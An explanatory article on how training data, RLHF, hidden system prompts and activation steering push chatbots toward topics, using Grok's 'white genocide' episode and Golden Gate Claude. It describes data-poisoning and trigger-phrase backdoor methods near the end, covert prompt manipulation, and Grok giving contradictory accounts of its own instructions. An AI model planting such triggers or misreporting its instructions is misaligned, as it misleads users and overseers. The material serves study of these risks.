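# How training data, system prompts and human feedback steer a chatbot toward a topic

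## What it means to steer a chatbot toward a topic

In May 2025, a user on X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to check a baseball player's salary. Grok answered with remarks about South African politics, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025).

Nothing in the question called for South Africa, so the subject must have come from somewhere else. It may have come from the text the model learned from, the examples that taught it how to answer, the ratings that favoured some answers over others, or an instruction the user could not see. Any of these can produce the same odd reply, so a reader cannot identify the cause from the reply alone. One odd reply also does not establish a tendency, because chatbots produce their answers partly at random, and over millions of conversations almost any subject will come up uninvited. *Topical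 emphasis* is a model's tendency to bring up a subject more often than the prompt or a fair reference justifies. Explaining a case of it requires some knowledge of how chatbots produce answers and a way to count how often the subject comes up.

### How developers build and run a chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, developers run a huge corpus through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the tokens that came next in the text get a higher probability. The result is a *base model*, which is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states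 in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives two sentences about Bush's presidency and stops.

That further training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*: developers collect example prompts with good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Then come *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Developers use the pairs to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) the chatbot generates answers, called *rollouts*, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from straying too far from where it began.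 In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (usually the fine-tuned one), KL measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of differing. The best solution is known exactly: $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose every answer that mentions some subject scores $b$ points more than it otherwise would. The odds of a mention then go up by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$, so a small bonus can matter a good deal when $\beta$ is small. But an answer to which the reference model gives no probability stays at zero, whatever its score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on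 this kind of training, makes the same point in calling reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". A subject has to appear in some rollout before a reward can spread it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in practice, companies rarely go through the stages only once; they keep updating the preference data and the reward models, which gives a habit several chances to pass through the loop. The best-documented pipeline is probably the one in *Olmo 3*, by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), who released the data and the intermediate models from every stage. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected "midtraining" text, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. For their larger model, these stages took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine. For the preference stage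 they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the final reinforcement learning, much of the reward came from automatic checks of the answers. They also deliberately included instruction examples in the midtraining text, so a base model may not be a clean record of what people write on the internet, which matters to anyone using one as a point of comparison.

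When the chatbot runs, the operator's *system prompt*, which the user usually does not see, goes in front of the conversation. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. A topic has an opening at every step:

| Stage | How a topic can enter |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The subject fills a large share of the corpus |
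| Supervised fine-tuning | The example answers mention it or lean toward it |
| Preference pairs | Raters tend to pick the answer that has it |
| Reward model | The score goes up for it, whether or not the raters cared |
| Reinforcement learning | Rollouts that contain it score well and become more common |
| System prompt | The operator's text names it |
| Conversation | The user or an earlier answer raised it, and it is still in the text |
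| Sampling | One chance token starts a sentence that leads to it |

### Counting mentions

Take a set $Q$ of prompts that do not ask for topic $t$, and let $y_q$ be the model's answer to prompt $q$. The *mention rate* is the share of answers in which the topic appears:

$$M(t)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}[\,t\in y_q\,].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026), a paper on brands planted in chatbot answers, uses this formula with a brand in place of the topic.

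Deciding whether $t$ is in $y_q$ is harder than it looks. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) first searched for brand names as plain strings of letters, so it counted a mention of the accounting firm EY whenever an answer contained "they", "key" or "journey". A stricter matching rule cut EY's count from 2,912 answers to 437. A topic such as politics has no single name to match, so the researcher needs a word list or a second model as judge, and either will also make mistakes.

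*Lift* compares the mention rate with that of a reference, such as an earlier version of the model or human writing:

$$L=\frac{M_{\text{model}}(t)}{M_{\text{reference}}(t)}.$$

A rise of 175% is a lift of 2.75, because lift includes the original 100%. Lift alone can mislead when a word is very rare or very common. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared how often words appeared in biomedical abstracts with the frequency expected from earlier years, and reported both the ratio and the difference. In their example, one word rises from 0.001 to 0.01 of abstracts and another from 0.5 to 0.6. The first has a lift of 10 but appears in fewer than one additional abstract per hundred, while the second has a lift of only 1.2 but appears in ten more per hundred.

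Rare topics also need large samples. If a model mentions a topic in one answer out of a thousand, a test with a hundred prompts will miss it about nine times in ten. If the reference never mentions the topic, lift is undefined and only the difference can be used.

An invented example shows how much the choice of prompts and reference matters. Suppose users suspect that a new version of a chatbot mentions lighthouses too often. A tester gives two sets of prompts to the new version, the earlier version and a group of people, then counts the answers that mention a lighthouse.

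| Prompts | New version | Earlier version | Human writers | Lift over earlier version | Lift over humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 everyday requests | 22 (2.2%) | 8 (0.8%) | 4 (0.4%) | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| 200 requests for a seaside story | 90 (45%) | 75 (37.5%) | 100 (50%) | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Both sets together | 112 (9.3%) | 83 (6.9%) | 104 (8.7%) | 1.35 | 1.08 |

The users are right that the new version mentions lighthouses too often in everyday requests, but in seaside stories it mentions them slightly less often than people do. A tester who pooled the two sets and compared the total with human writing would find almost no difference, because most of the lighthouses appear in the stories and hide the excess elsewhere. The earlier version is the right reference for finding out whether an update changed something, while human writing is better for judging whether the result is strange.

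Published figures for the word "delves" in scientific abstracts show the same thing with real data. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports a rise from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, a lift of about 68. Kobak and colleagues put the lift at 28, but they counted abstracts containing the word rather than occurrences, and used a projection from 2021 and 2022 as their reference. Neither number is wrong, though both presumably understate how much more often chatbots use the word than people do, since many of the 2024 abstracts were written without a chatbot.

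Using the base model as the reference creates a different problem. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes an experiment with open prompts like "think of a food", each sampled fifty times. In every domain tested, the chatbot's choices clustered on far fewer topics than the base model's did. Almost any topic a chatbot favours will therefore show lift over its base model, simply because the chatbot's choices vary less.

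The format of a prompt can completely hide a model's preference for a topic. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave sixteen models short neutral openings such as "Actually," and left out the chat template, the markup that tells a model it is in a conversation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of cases. With the template, models often just asked what the user would like to discuss. Access to tools also matters. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), different models wrote similar essays when free to choose their subject, but chose different tasks when given tools. A mention rate always applies to a model with a particular set of prompts and a particular format.

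### Stance, agreement and style

A model's *stance* is the position it takes on a subject, and its *emphasis* is how often it brings the subject up. Fast Company (2025) quotes a Grok reply to another baseball question that set out the claim of "white genocide" and then added that South African courts had called the narrative "imagined". The reply gave the subject a great deal of emphasis without taking a firm stance. Because the two can differ in this way, researchers who count brand mentions also distinguish between them. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) counts both negative remarks and recommendations as mentions, and *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* uses a separate rate for answers that present the brand as an option.

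A chatbot's stance can also change while its emphasis stays the same. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, altered a model's internal state and gave it multiple-choice questions about abortion. One alteration raised the share of anti-abortion choices by 50%. Every question was already about abortion, so a mention rate could not have shown the change.

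When a tester's prompts contain opinions, it is easy to mistake the chatbot's agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, for emphasis on a topic. A chatbot that praises cycling to cyclists and driving to drivers doesn't favour either. To separate the two, a tester can first keep the subject fixed and vary the opinion the user expresses, which tests for sycophancy. Only a second test, with both the subject and the opinion removed from the prompt, can show emphasis, because the chatbot must then raise the subject unprompted.

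A habit of style affects how a model writes on any subject. Kobak and colleagues sorted words whose use had grown unusually into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate". Nearly all the growth was in content words during the COVID pandemic and in style words in 2024. "Delves" is a style word, because replacing it with "looks" doesn't change what an abstract is about. An overused word is therefore not always a topic. Some words fall between the two groups, such as "goblin", which OpenAI's models began using as a figure of speech. Replacing it with "bug" may keep the meaning of the sentence, but the sentence no longer mentions a creature.

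A large lift does not by itself show steering, which is why the definition includes the phrase "gives reason for". An epidemic drove the word "zika" to 40 times its expected frequency in biomedical abstracts in 2017, a higher ratio than "delves" ever reached in the same data. An assistant on a cookery site mentions food in nearly every answer, but its lift is near 1 because a human cook would do the same with the same questions. Its lift would be higher if it kept turning to dinner when people asked about tax, or worked one brand of pan into every recipe. It seems best to look for the reason in what the user asked and in the evident purpose of the product, and to treat a hidden instruction as a possible cause of emphasis. The system prompt is part of the prompt, but if its instructions counted as reasons, a hidden instruction to discuss South African politics would justify the emphasis it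 caused.

Safety warnings are harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot starts adding advice to see a doctor to its answers about stretching. It now gives this advice much more often than its earlier version did, but perhaps no more often than a cautious physiotherapist would. People who disagree about whether this is emphasis disagree about what a careful answer contains, and counting the warnings can't settle that. Emphasis isn't necessarily bad either, since a developer may want more warnings and train the chatbot to give them.

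### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) announced an altered version of Claude 3 Sonnet that is the clearest demonstration that something inside a model can produce emphasis. It was online for 24 hours that May. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison, in a piece also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it for pelican names, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The blog AI Weirdness shows a request for a pancake recipe that explicitly banned bridges; the model agreed to help and then praised the views from the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic said the bridge turned up in replies to "most queries" but did not give a numerical mention rate.

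Anthropic's engineers had added no training examples and no system prompt. They changed the strength of one *feature*. As a model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space of very many dimensions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, started from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this space. To find the directions they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rebuilds the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at the middle layer as a sum of a few parts taken from a large stock:

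$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is. Training penalises activity, so most features are zero most of the time. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token. One feature responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures.

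To steer the model, the researchers fixed that feature's activity at a chosen value $c$ and left everything else as it was, including the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Only one term of the sum changes, so the new activations are

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\big(c-f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

and the later layers carry on from there. As the 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* explains, they did this at every token, the user's words included. With $c$ at ten times the highest value they had observed in ordinary text, the model started to describe itself as the bridge. Values around a hundred times the maximum typically reduced it to nonsense, such as one token repeated without end.

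The label "bridge feature" is a little too narrow. Strong activations are nearly all about the bridge, but weaker ones extend to other bridges and monuments, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the text that activates the feature at all is unrelated to the bridge. Features can also affect subjects their labels don't suggest. In Anthropic's follow-up tests, turning up a feature for anti-abortion views moved the model's answers on immigration by 21.6%, while turning up a feature for immigration itself moved them by only 3.9%.

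The demonstration shows that a constant push inside the network is enough to make a chatbot emphasize a topic across unrelated requests, even against the user's instructions and with nothing in the text of the conversation to account for it. It does not show that ordinary training produces emphasis in this way. The researchers chose the feature by hand and usually had to set it to values outside its natural range, whereas training changes a great many weights at once and nobody picks the direction.

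Some evidence suggests that training can leave a similar push in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran the same random web text through each model before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens across 10,000 texts. The average difference indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. Adding a scaled-up copy of this difference to the activations while the model wrote had an effect much like Golden Gate Claude's. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model that had acquired a liking for cats produced a "cozy cat coffee".

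The likely explanation is overfitting. When every example shares one subject, the model can lower its error by favoring that subject whatever the input. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, though in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well. Commercial chatbots learn from far more varied examples than these 33 models, and the paper warns against assuming that broad chat training leaves the same kind of trace.

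## System prompts: instructions the user does not see

Anthropic had to alter a model's internal activations to make Golden Gate Claude. An operator can push a chatbot toward a subject with far less effort, by adding a sentence to its system prompt. With $\theta$ for the weights and $s$ for the system prompt, the probability of an answer $y$ to a conversation $x$ is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid s,x)=\prod_i\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s,x,y_{<i}),$$

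where $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it in the answer. An operator who edits $s$ changes the probabilities for every later answer and leaves $\theta$ as it was. There is no training run to wait for, so the edit acts from the next question on, and it stops acting when the operator takes it out.

System prompts can greatly change how a chatbot responds. Willison notes in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that OpenAI used system instructions to build ChatGPT's "study mode", which asks questions and gives hints where the ordinary chatbot would give the answer. Even an example in a prompt can introduce a subject into answers. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how to decline a request for a birthday banner with Sonic the Hedgehog on it, and the sample answer offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want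 to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) typed in the same request, and the chatbot offered almost the same axolotl. Willison wondered whether Claude would now be slightly more likely to mention axolotls in general. Testing this would require counting axolotls in unrelated answers, with and without the example in the prompt.

### Why an instruction spills into unrelated answers

A language model, unlike a conventional program, has no separate step that tests whether a rule applies before carrying it out. The instruction comes before every question, relevant or not, and only its wording and the model's training determine when it has an effect. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models don't precisely understand their system prompts but predict the next word.

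It matters a lot whether an instruction includes a condition. In April 2026 Anthropic added a rule to Claude's prompt against giving diet and exercise figures if a user "shows signs of disordered eating". AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* recounts that Google's image generator had a much broader instruction in 2024, to include different genders and ethnicities in "each depiction including people", and that the generator produced black and brown Vikings, Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers.

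Unrelated questions also vastly outnumber related ones, so a fairly low error rate is enough to make a chatbot look obsessed with a topic. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one question in a thousand is about South Africa, and that an instruction about the country causes the chatbot to mention it in 5% of its answers to the others. Users will then see about fifty irrelevant mentions for every question about South Africa.

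Web search adds retrieved pages to a chatbot's context, and a memory feature adds notes from earlier conversations. Like the system prompt, this text goes to the right of the bar in the formula. In July 2025, xAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that its new Grok 4 had trouble with the question "What is your surname?" because it had no surname and searched the web, where it found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". This is a partial exception to the rule that a prompt stops acting when the operator removes it, because answers that a chatbot wrote under an old prompt can stay on the web and come back to it through search.

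### Two changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users on X found a new line in Grok's web search instructions telling it to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He said that xAI reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. The line steered Grok away from a subject, so its effect would appear as a lift below 1, meaning fewer mentions of Musk and Trump when users asked who spread misinformation.

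The change in May had the opposite effect. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone modified the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. That day Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about video games, a wrestling match, proposed cuts to Medicaid, the renaming of HBO's streaming service and the difficulty of replacing enterprise software. Cheddar reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the words "is this true?" and received a reply about attacks on white farmers. CNBC reproduced the behaviour. Grok apologised to users who complained and then said more about South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

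Some replies answered the user's question before turning to South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* quotes one that gave a statistic for the baseball player Gunnar Henderson and then continued, "Regarding the South African context", although the user had not mentioned South Africa. Most likely, that context was in the system prompt and the model treated it as part of what it had to answer.

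It is a little unclear how long this lasted. 404 Media reported that it went on for a few hours on Wednesday, and Cheddar wrote that the replies appeared to have stopped spreading by Thursday, after someone had deleted them. xAI said when the prompt was changed but not when it was fixed, so the altered prompt may have been in place for longer than people noticed its effects.

xAI's explanation came late on Thursday. VentureBeat printed the statement in full. It attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies, and it acknowledged that the change had got round xAI's review process. ("Unauthorized" means that the person lacked permission, which is not the same as an accident.) The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks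 so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. It did not give the wording of the modification, the name of the person who made it, the motive, or the way that person had avoided review.

Researchers suspected the system prompt before xAI confirmed it. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that a subtler change, to the model's weights, would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. His first claim is too strong, because the models described above that were fine-tuned on narrow material also brought their subject into unrelated text. In the same article, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech raised a botched fine-tuning run as a possible cause. The timing is better evidence for the prompt, because the replies began suddenly and ended within a day or so.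 But a company switching to a faulty model and back could produce the same timing, so without xAI's statement the prompt would be only the most likely explanation.

### Grok's account of its own instructions

The wording that circulated afterwards came from Grok itself, which produced a paragraph supposedly taken from its prompt when users asked. AI Futures Project reprinted the paragraph with a warning that it might be a hallucination. It instructed Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and reflect that view in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". Golbeck supposed that someone had made a mistake that caused an intended response to come up more often than planned. But if the paragraph is authentic, Grok was following its instructions when it gave the irrelevant replies.

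A chatbot's account of its own system prompt is weak evidence. A model can copy out a prompt that is in its context, but it can also make up a plausible one, and the reader can't tell which it has done. Grok also contradicted itself. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it told some users it had been instructed to treat the "white genocide" claim as real, but told CNBC it had not been programmed to promote the claim. Later it blamed a "rogue employee", an explanation it could have picked up from xAI's announcement, since Grok can search posts on X.

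The alleged text matches the replies, including their mentions of farm attacks and the song "Kill the Boer", but the model could have invented a matching prompt by drawing on the replies, which were widespread on X. The match is also imperfect, because the alleged text told the model to accept the narrative as real, while the reply about Henderson ended by citing mainstream analyses that found no conclusive evidence of genocide.

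The account would have been more convincing if the result had been repeated. Willison asked ChatGPT for the study-mode prompt in several different ways and got the same text each time, which would be unlikely if the model were making it up.

The unauthorized change may also have affected Grok's answers on another subject. On 15 May Grok expressed doubt that six million Jews died in the Holocaust and suggested that numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". The paragraph from Grok calls for scepticism toward mainstream narratives about South Africa, and The Decoder suggested that the chatbot had extended this scepticism to the Holocaust. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI also attributed the reply to the change. That explanation works only if the altered prompt was still in place when Grok wrote the reply, or if some of its effects persisted in the conversation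 or in search results. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know when the prompt was repaired.

### Whether the published prompts match the ones in use

xAI's new openness faced its first real test within two months. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025 the company added public instructions to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok praised Hitler a few days later, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes, and xAI removed the second instruction. So far the repository had done its job, since reporters could read the suspect lines. But xAI's own account of the incident blamed different text, including the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this sentence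 appeared nowhere in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and the public copy had evidently parted from the one in use.

Later records suggest that updates became rare. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page listed the last update as 2 September. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary written when the repository was about a year old, put the last change six months earlier, in roughly November 2025. It seems more likely that xAI stopped updating the public copy than that the prompts themselves went unchanged for half a year, which would be unusual for a chatbot under active development. In July 2026, the company did release the source code of its coding tool, Grok Build, including the system prompts. Willison (2026) noticed that one of these prompts contained an instruction not to reveal its contents.

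Most other companies publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to include the system prompt in their report on each model, along with the topics on which the model should refuse instructions.

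Since 2024, Anthropic has published the current and past system prompts of its Claude apps. Anyone can compare versions to see which subjects the company has started or stopped steering. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) found that Anthropic had dropped a statement that Donald Trump was the current president. The older model had needed it because its training data ended too early. The September version added a long passage against reproducing song lyrics, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence, but the prompt doesn't include a reason for the rule, so the connection is likely but unconfirmed.

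The published text is also incomplete, because it leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools and apparently the blocks that Anthropic adds for memory, past conversations and web search. The evidence for those blocks is partly Claude's own account, which deserves the same caution as Grok's. That account has some support, because Claude described detailed rules for a tool that the published prompt never mentions.

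### Sponsored content

Advertising gives a company a reason to steer a chatbot toward a subject. In 2025 AI Futures Project imagined ChatGPT mentioning a particular brand of antidepressant to users who said they were sad. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest plans, and by August it had extended them to several other countries. Unlike the imagined promotion, the ads described in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) are labelled as sponsored, kept visually separate from the answer and not shown near sensitive topics such as mental health or politics. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads.

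On this description, the advertisement depends on the subject of the conversation but does not influence the answer. A meal-kit offer underneath a recipe wouldn't count toward the mention rate, because the model didn't write it. OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Users can't inspect the text and training this promise covers, but they could check whether answers on the plans with advertising mention advertisers' brands more often than answers on the plans without it. If the promise holds and both plans use the same model, they should not.

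### What a prompt cannot show

Even a complete and current prompt would not show what the model learned in training. For example, after xAI removed the February instruction, Grok at first named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) found that by April 2025 Grok was answering that the question had no clear answer, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. Either further training or different search results would explain the change, but an outsider cannot tell which was responsible.

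Grok 4 showed the limit more clearly. When users asked for its opinion on divisive subjects, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts first. No line in its prompt called for this, so the habit had another source. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that xAI added a line to the prompt against relying on Musk's stated beliefs and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

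AI Futures Project argues that publishing system prompts prevents only the quickest and crudest manipulation, because a patient company could use fine-tuning to get a subtler effect. It recommends that companies also publish their specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. These would reveal more about a developer's aims, but not whether training had achieved them or what the company told the people who rate the model's answers.

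A tester can try to separate the two causes by sending the same questions through the interface for software developers, where the chat app's prompt doesn't apply. If the subject disappears, the app's prompt was probably responsible. But the developer interface may have hidden text of its own. When Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through it, the model gave the right one, which it could not have learned in training. xAI's repository also includes text that the company adds before developers' requests to Grok.

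A system prompt sometimes reveals a habit the model learned in training, because the developer has written an instruction against it. Anthropic once told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", dropped the instruction for Opus 4.7, and restored it for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's instructions for its Codex coding tool forbid talk of goblins, gremlins and other creatures unless the user's query clearly calls for it, presumably because the tool had been mentioning them when they weren't relevant.

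## Pretraining text: how the mix of documents affects what a model brings up

Even without a system prompt, a model can bring up some subjects more often than others. Some of these tendencies come from pretraining, when the model learns from its corpus without instructions about which subjects are important.

Training works on one position in the text at a time. Suppose a context $c$, say the words "The United", occurs $n(c)$ times in the corpus, and the token $w$ comes next in $n(c,w)$ of those places. The model's total error over those places is

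$$-\sum_w n(c,w)\,\log p(w\mid c),$$

which is smallest when $p(w\mid c)=n(c,w)/n(c)$. The best the model can do is reproduce the shares in the text. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) uses the same two words to make this point: once training has converged, the probability of each continuation should equal its share in the corpus.

The simplest model of this kind is a table of counts, which *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes. To continue "Sherlock Holmes", the program looks up every word that ever followed those two words and picks one in proportion to its count. If the pair never occurred, it drops the older word and looks up the other one alone. A neural network keeps no such table. It can continue a sentence nobody has written before because it treats similar contexts alike. Even so, counts go a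 long way toward predicting its choices. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites work by Nguyen in which rules built from corpus counts gave the model's own top token up to 68–79% of the time. (Nguyen looked for the best rule for each token separately, so no single rule would do as well.)

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), models recalled a fact more reliably the more often it occurred in the corpus, in every language tested. A model can also default to subjects that are mentioned often. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in an Olmo model's corpus and found that a few, such as the United States and France, accounted for a large share. Frequently mentioned countries also tend to be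 larger (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model asked which of two countries is larger can do fairly well by choosing the one mentioned more often.

But a subject can fill a corpus and still hardly ever come up in answers. If $q(c)$ is the share of users' prompts that put the model in context $c$, the mention rate is

$$M(t)=\sum_c q(c)\,P(t\mid c).$$

The topic's share of the corpus is the same sum, with $q(c)$ replaced by each context's frequency in the corpus. Football results fill many web pages, but they follow team names and dates. A question about tax contains neither, so it is unlikely to lead the model to bring up football.

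### Thirty documents about a lighthouse

An invented example shows how much the context matters. A corpus has 100,000 passages that recommend something to see on the coast, and 1,000 of them recommend a lighthouse. Only 20 passages recommend something to see in the small town of Pellmouth. Twelve of these recommend the harbour, seven the museum and one the lighthouse. Someone then adds thirty passages that recommend a lighthouse to either the first group or the second.

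| Context | Lighthouse before | Lighthouse after |
|---|---|---|
| Something to see on the coast | 1,000 of 100,000 (1.00%) | 1,030 of 100,030 (1.03%) |
| Something to see in Pellmouth | 1 of 20 (5%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

Either way, the corpus gains thirty passages that mention a lighthouse. In the crowded context the change would be too small to notice, but in Pellmouth the harbour's share falls from 60% to 24% and the lighthouse becomes the likely answer. If $m$ of $n$ passages already contain the topic, adding $k$ more that contain it raises the topic's share by $k(n-m)/\big(n(n+k)\big)$, which is close to $k/n$ when the topic is rare and $k$ is small compared with $n$.

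A real model would probably mention the lighthouse less than 62% of the time, because it would also draw on what it had learned about other seaside towns, and it might start mentioning lighthouses for some of those towns too. Even at 62%, if one prompt in a million is about Pellmouth, the mention rate over all prompts rises by only about 0.6 in a million. To make a chatbot bring up lighthouses in conversations about anything, someone would have to change many crowded contexts, or find text that affects the model's output far beyond the contexts it appears in.

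### What developers keep, weight and repeat

Developers make changes on that scale all the time, usually without any topic in mind. If source $s$ supplies a fraction $w_s$ of the training text, and topic $t$ makes up a fraction $f_s(t)$ of that source, the topic's overall share is $\sum_s w_s f_s(t)$. Suppose lighthouses appear in 0.1% of web text and 0.5% of an encyclopaedia. With the encyclopaedia at 1% of the mixture and web text making up the rest, their overall share is 0.104%. If the developers raise the encyclopaedia to 20% so that the model learns more facts, the share rises to 0.18%, an increase of almost three quarters. Repeating the encyclopaedia about 25 times in training would give the same mixture, though a model presumably learns less from later repetitions.

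Filters have a similar effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters used for Dolma 3, the corpus of the Olmo 3 models. Rules reject pages from blocked addresses and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter keeps only text that is probably English, and a classifier then scores the remaining pages for quality. Developers usually train such classifiers to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia or has educational value, so an article about a battle or an insect species is likely to score higher than someone's account of their dinner. In Dolma 3 the passing score also depends on the page's topic, so the developers did adjust topics directly, though only to improve quality.

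Websites can also create repetition by copying from each other before any developer handles the text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The match rate was near the average for pages that mentioned football or the weather, but between 3% and 24% for pages that named political leaders and institutions. A model trained on this corpus would be exposed to the state's wording mainly in the contexts the state cares about.

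### Gibberish from 250 documents

An attacker planting text in a corpus can create a context even thinner than Pellmouth by inventing a phrase nobody else has written. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the invented trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the pretraining data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and trained 72 models in all.

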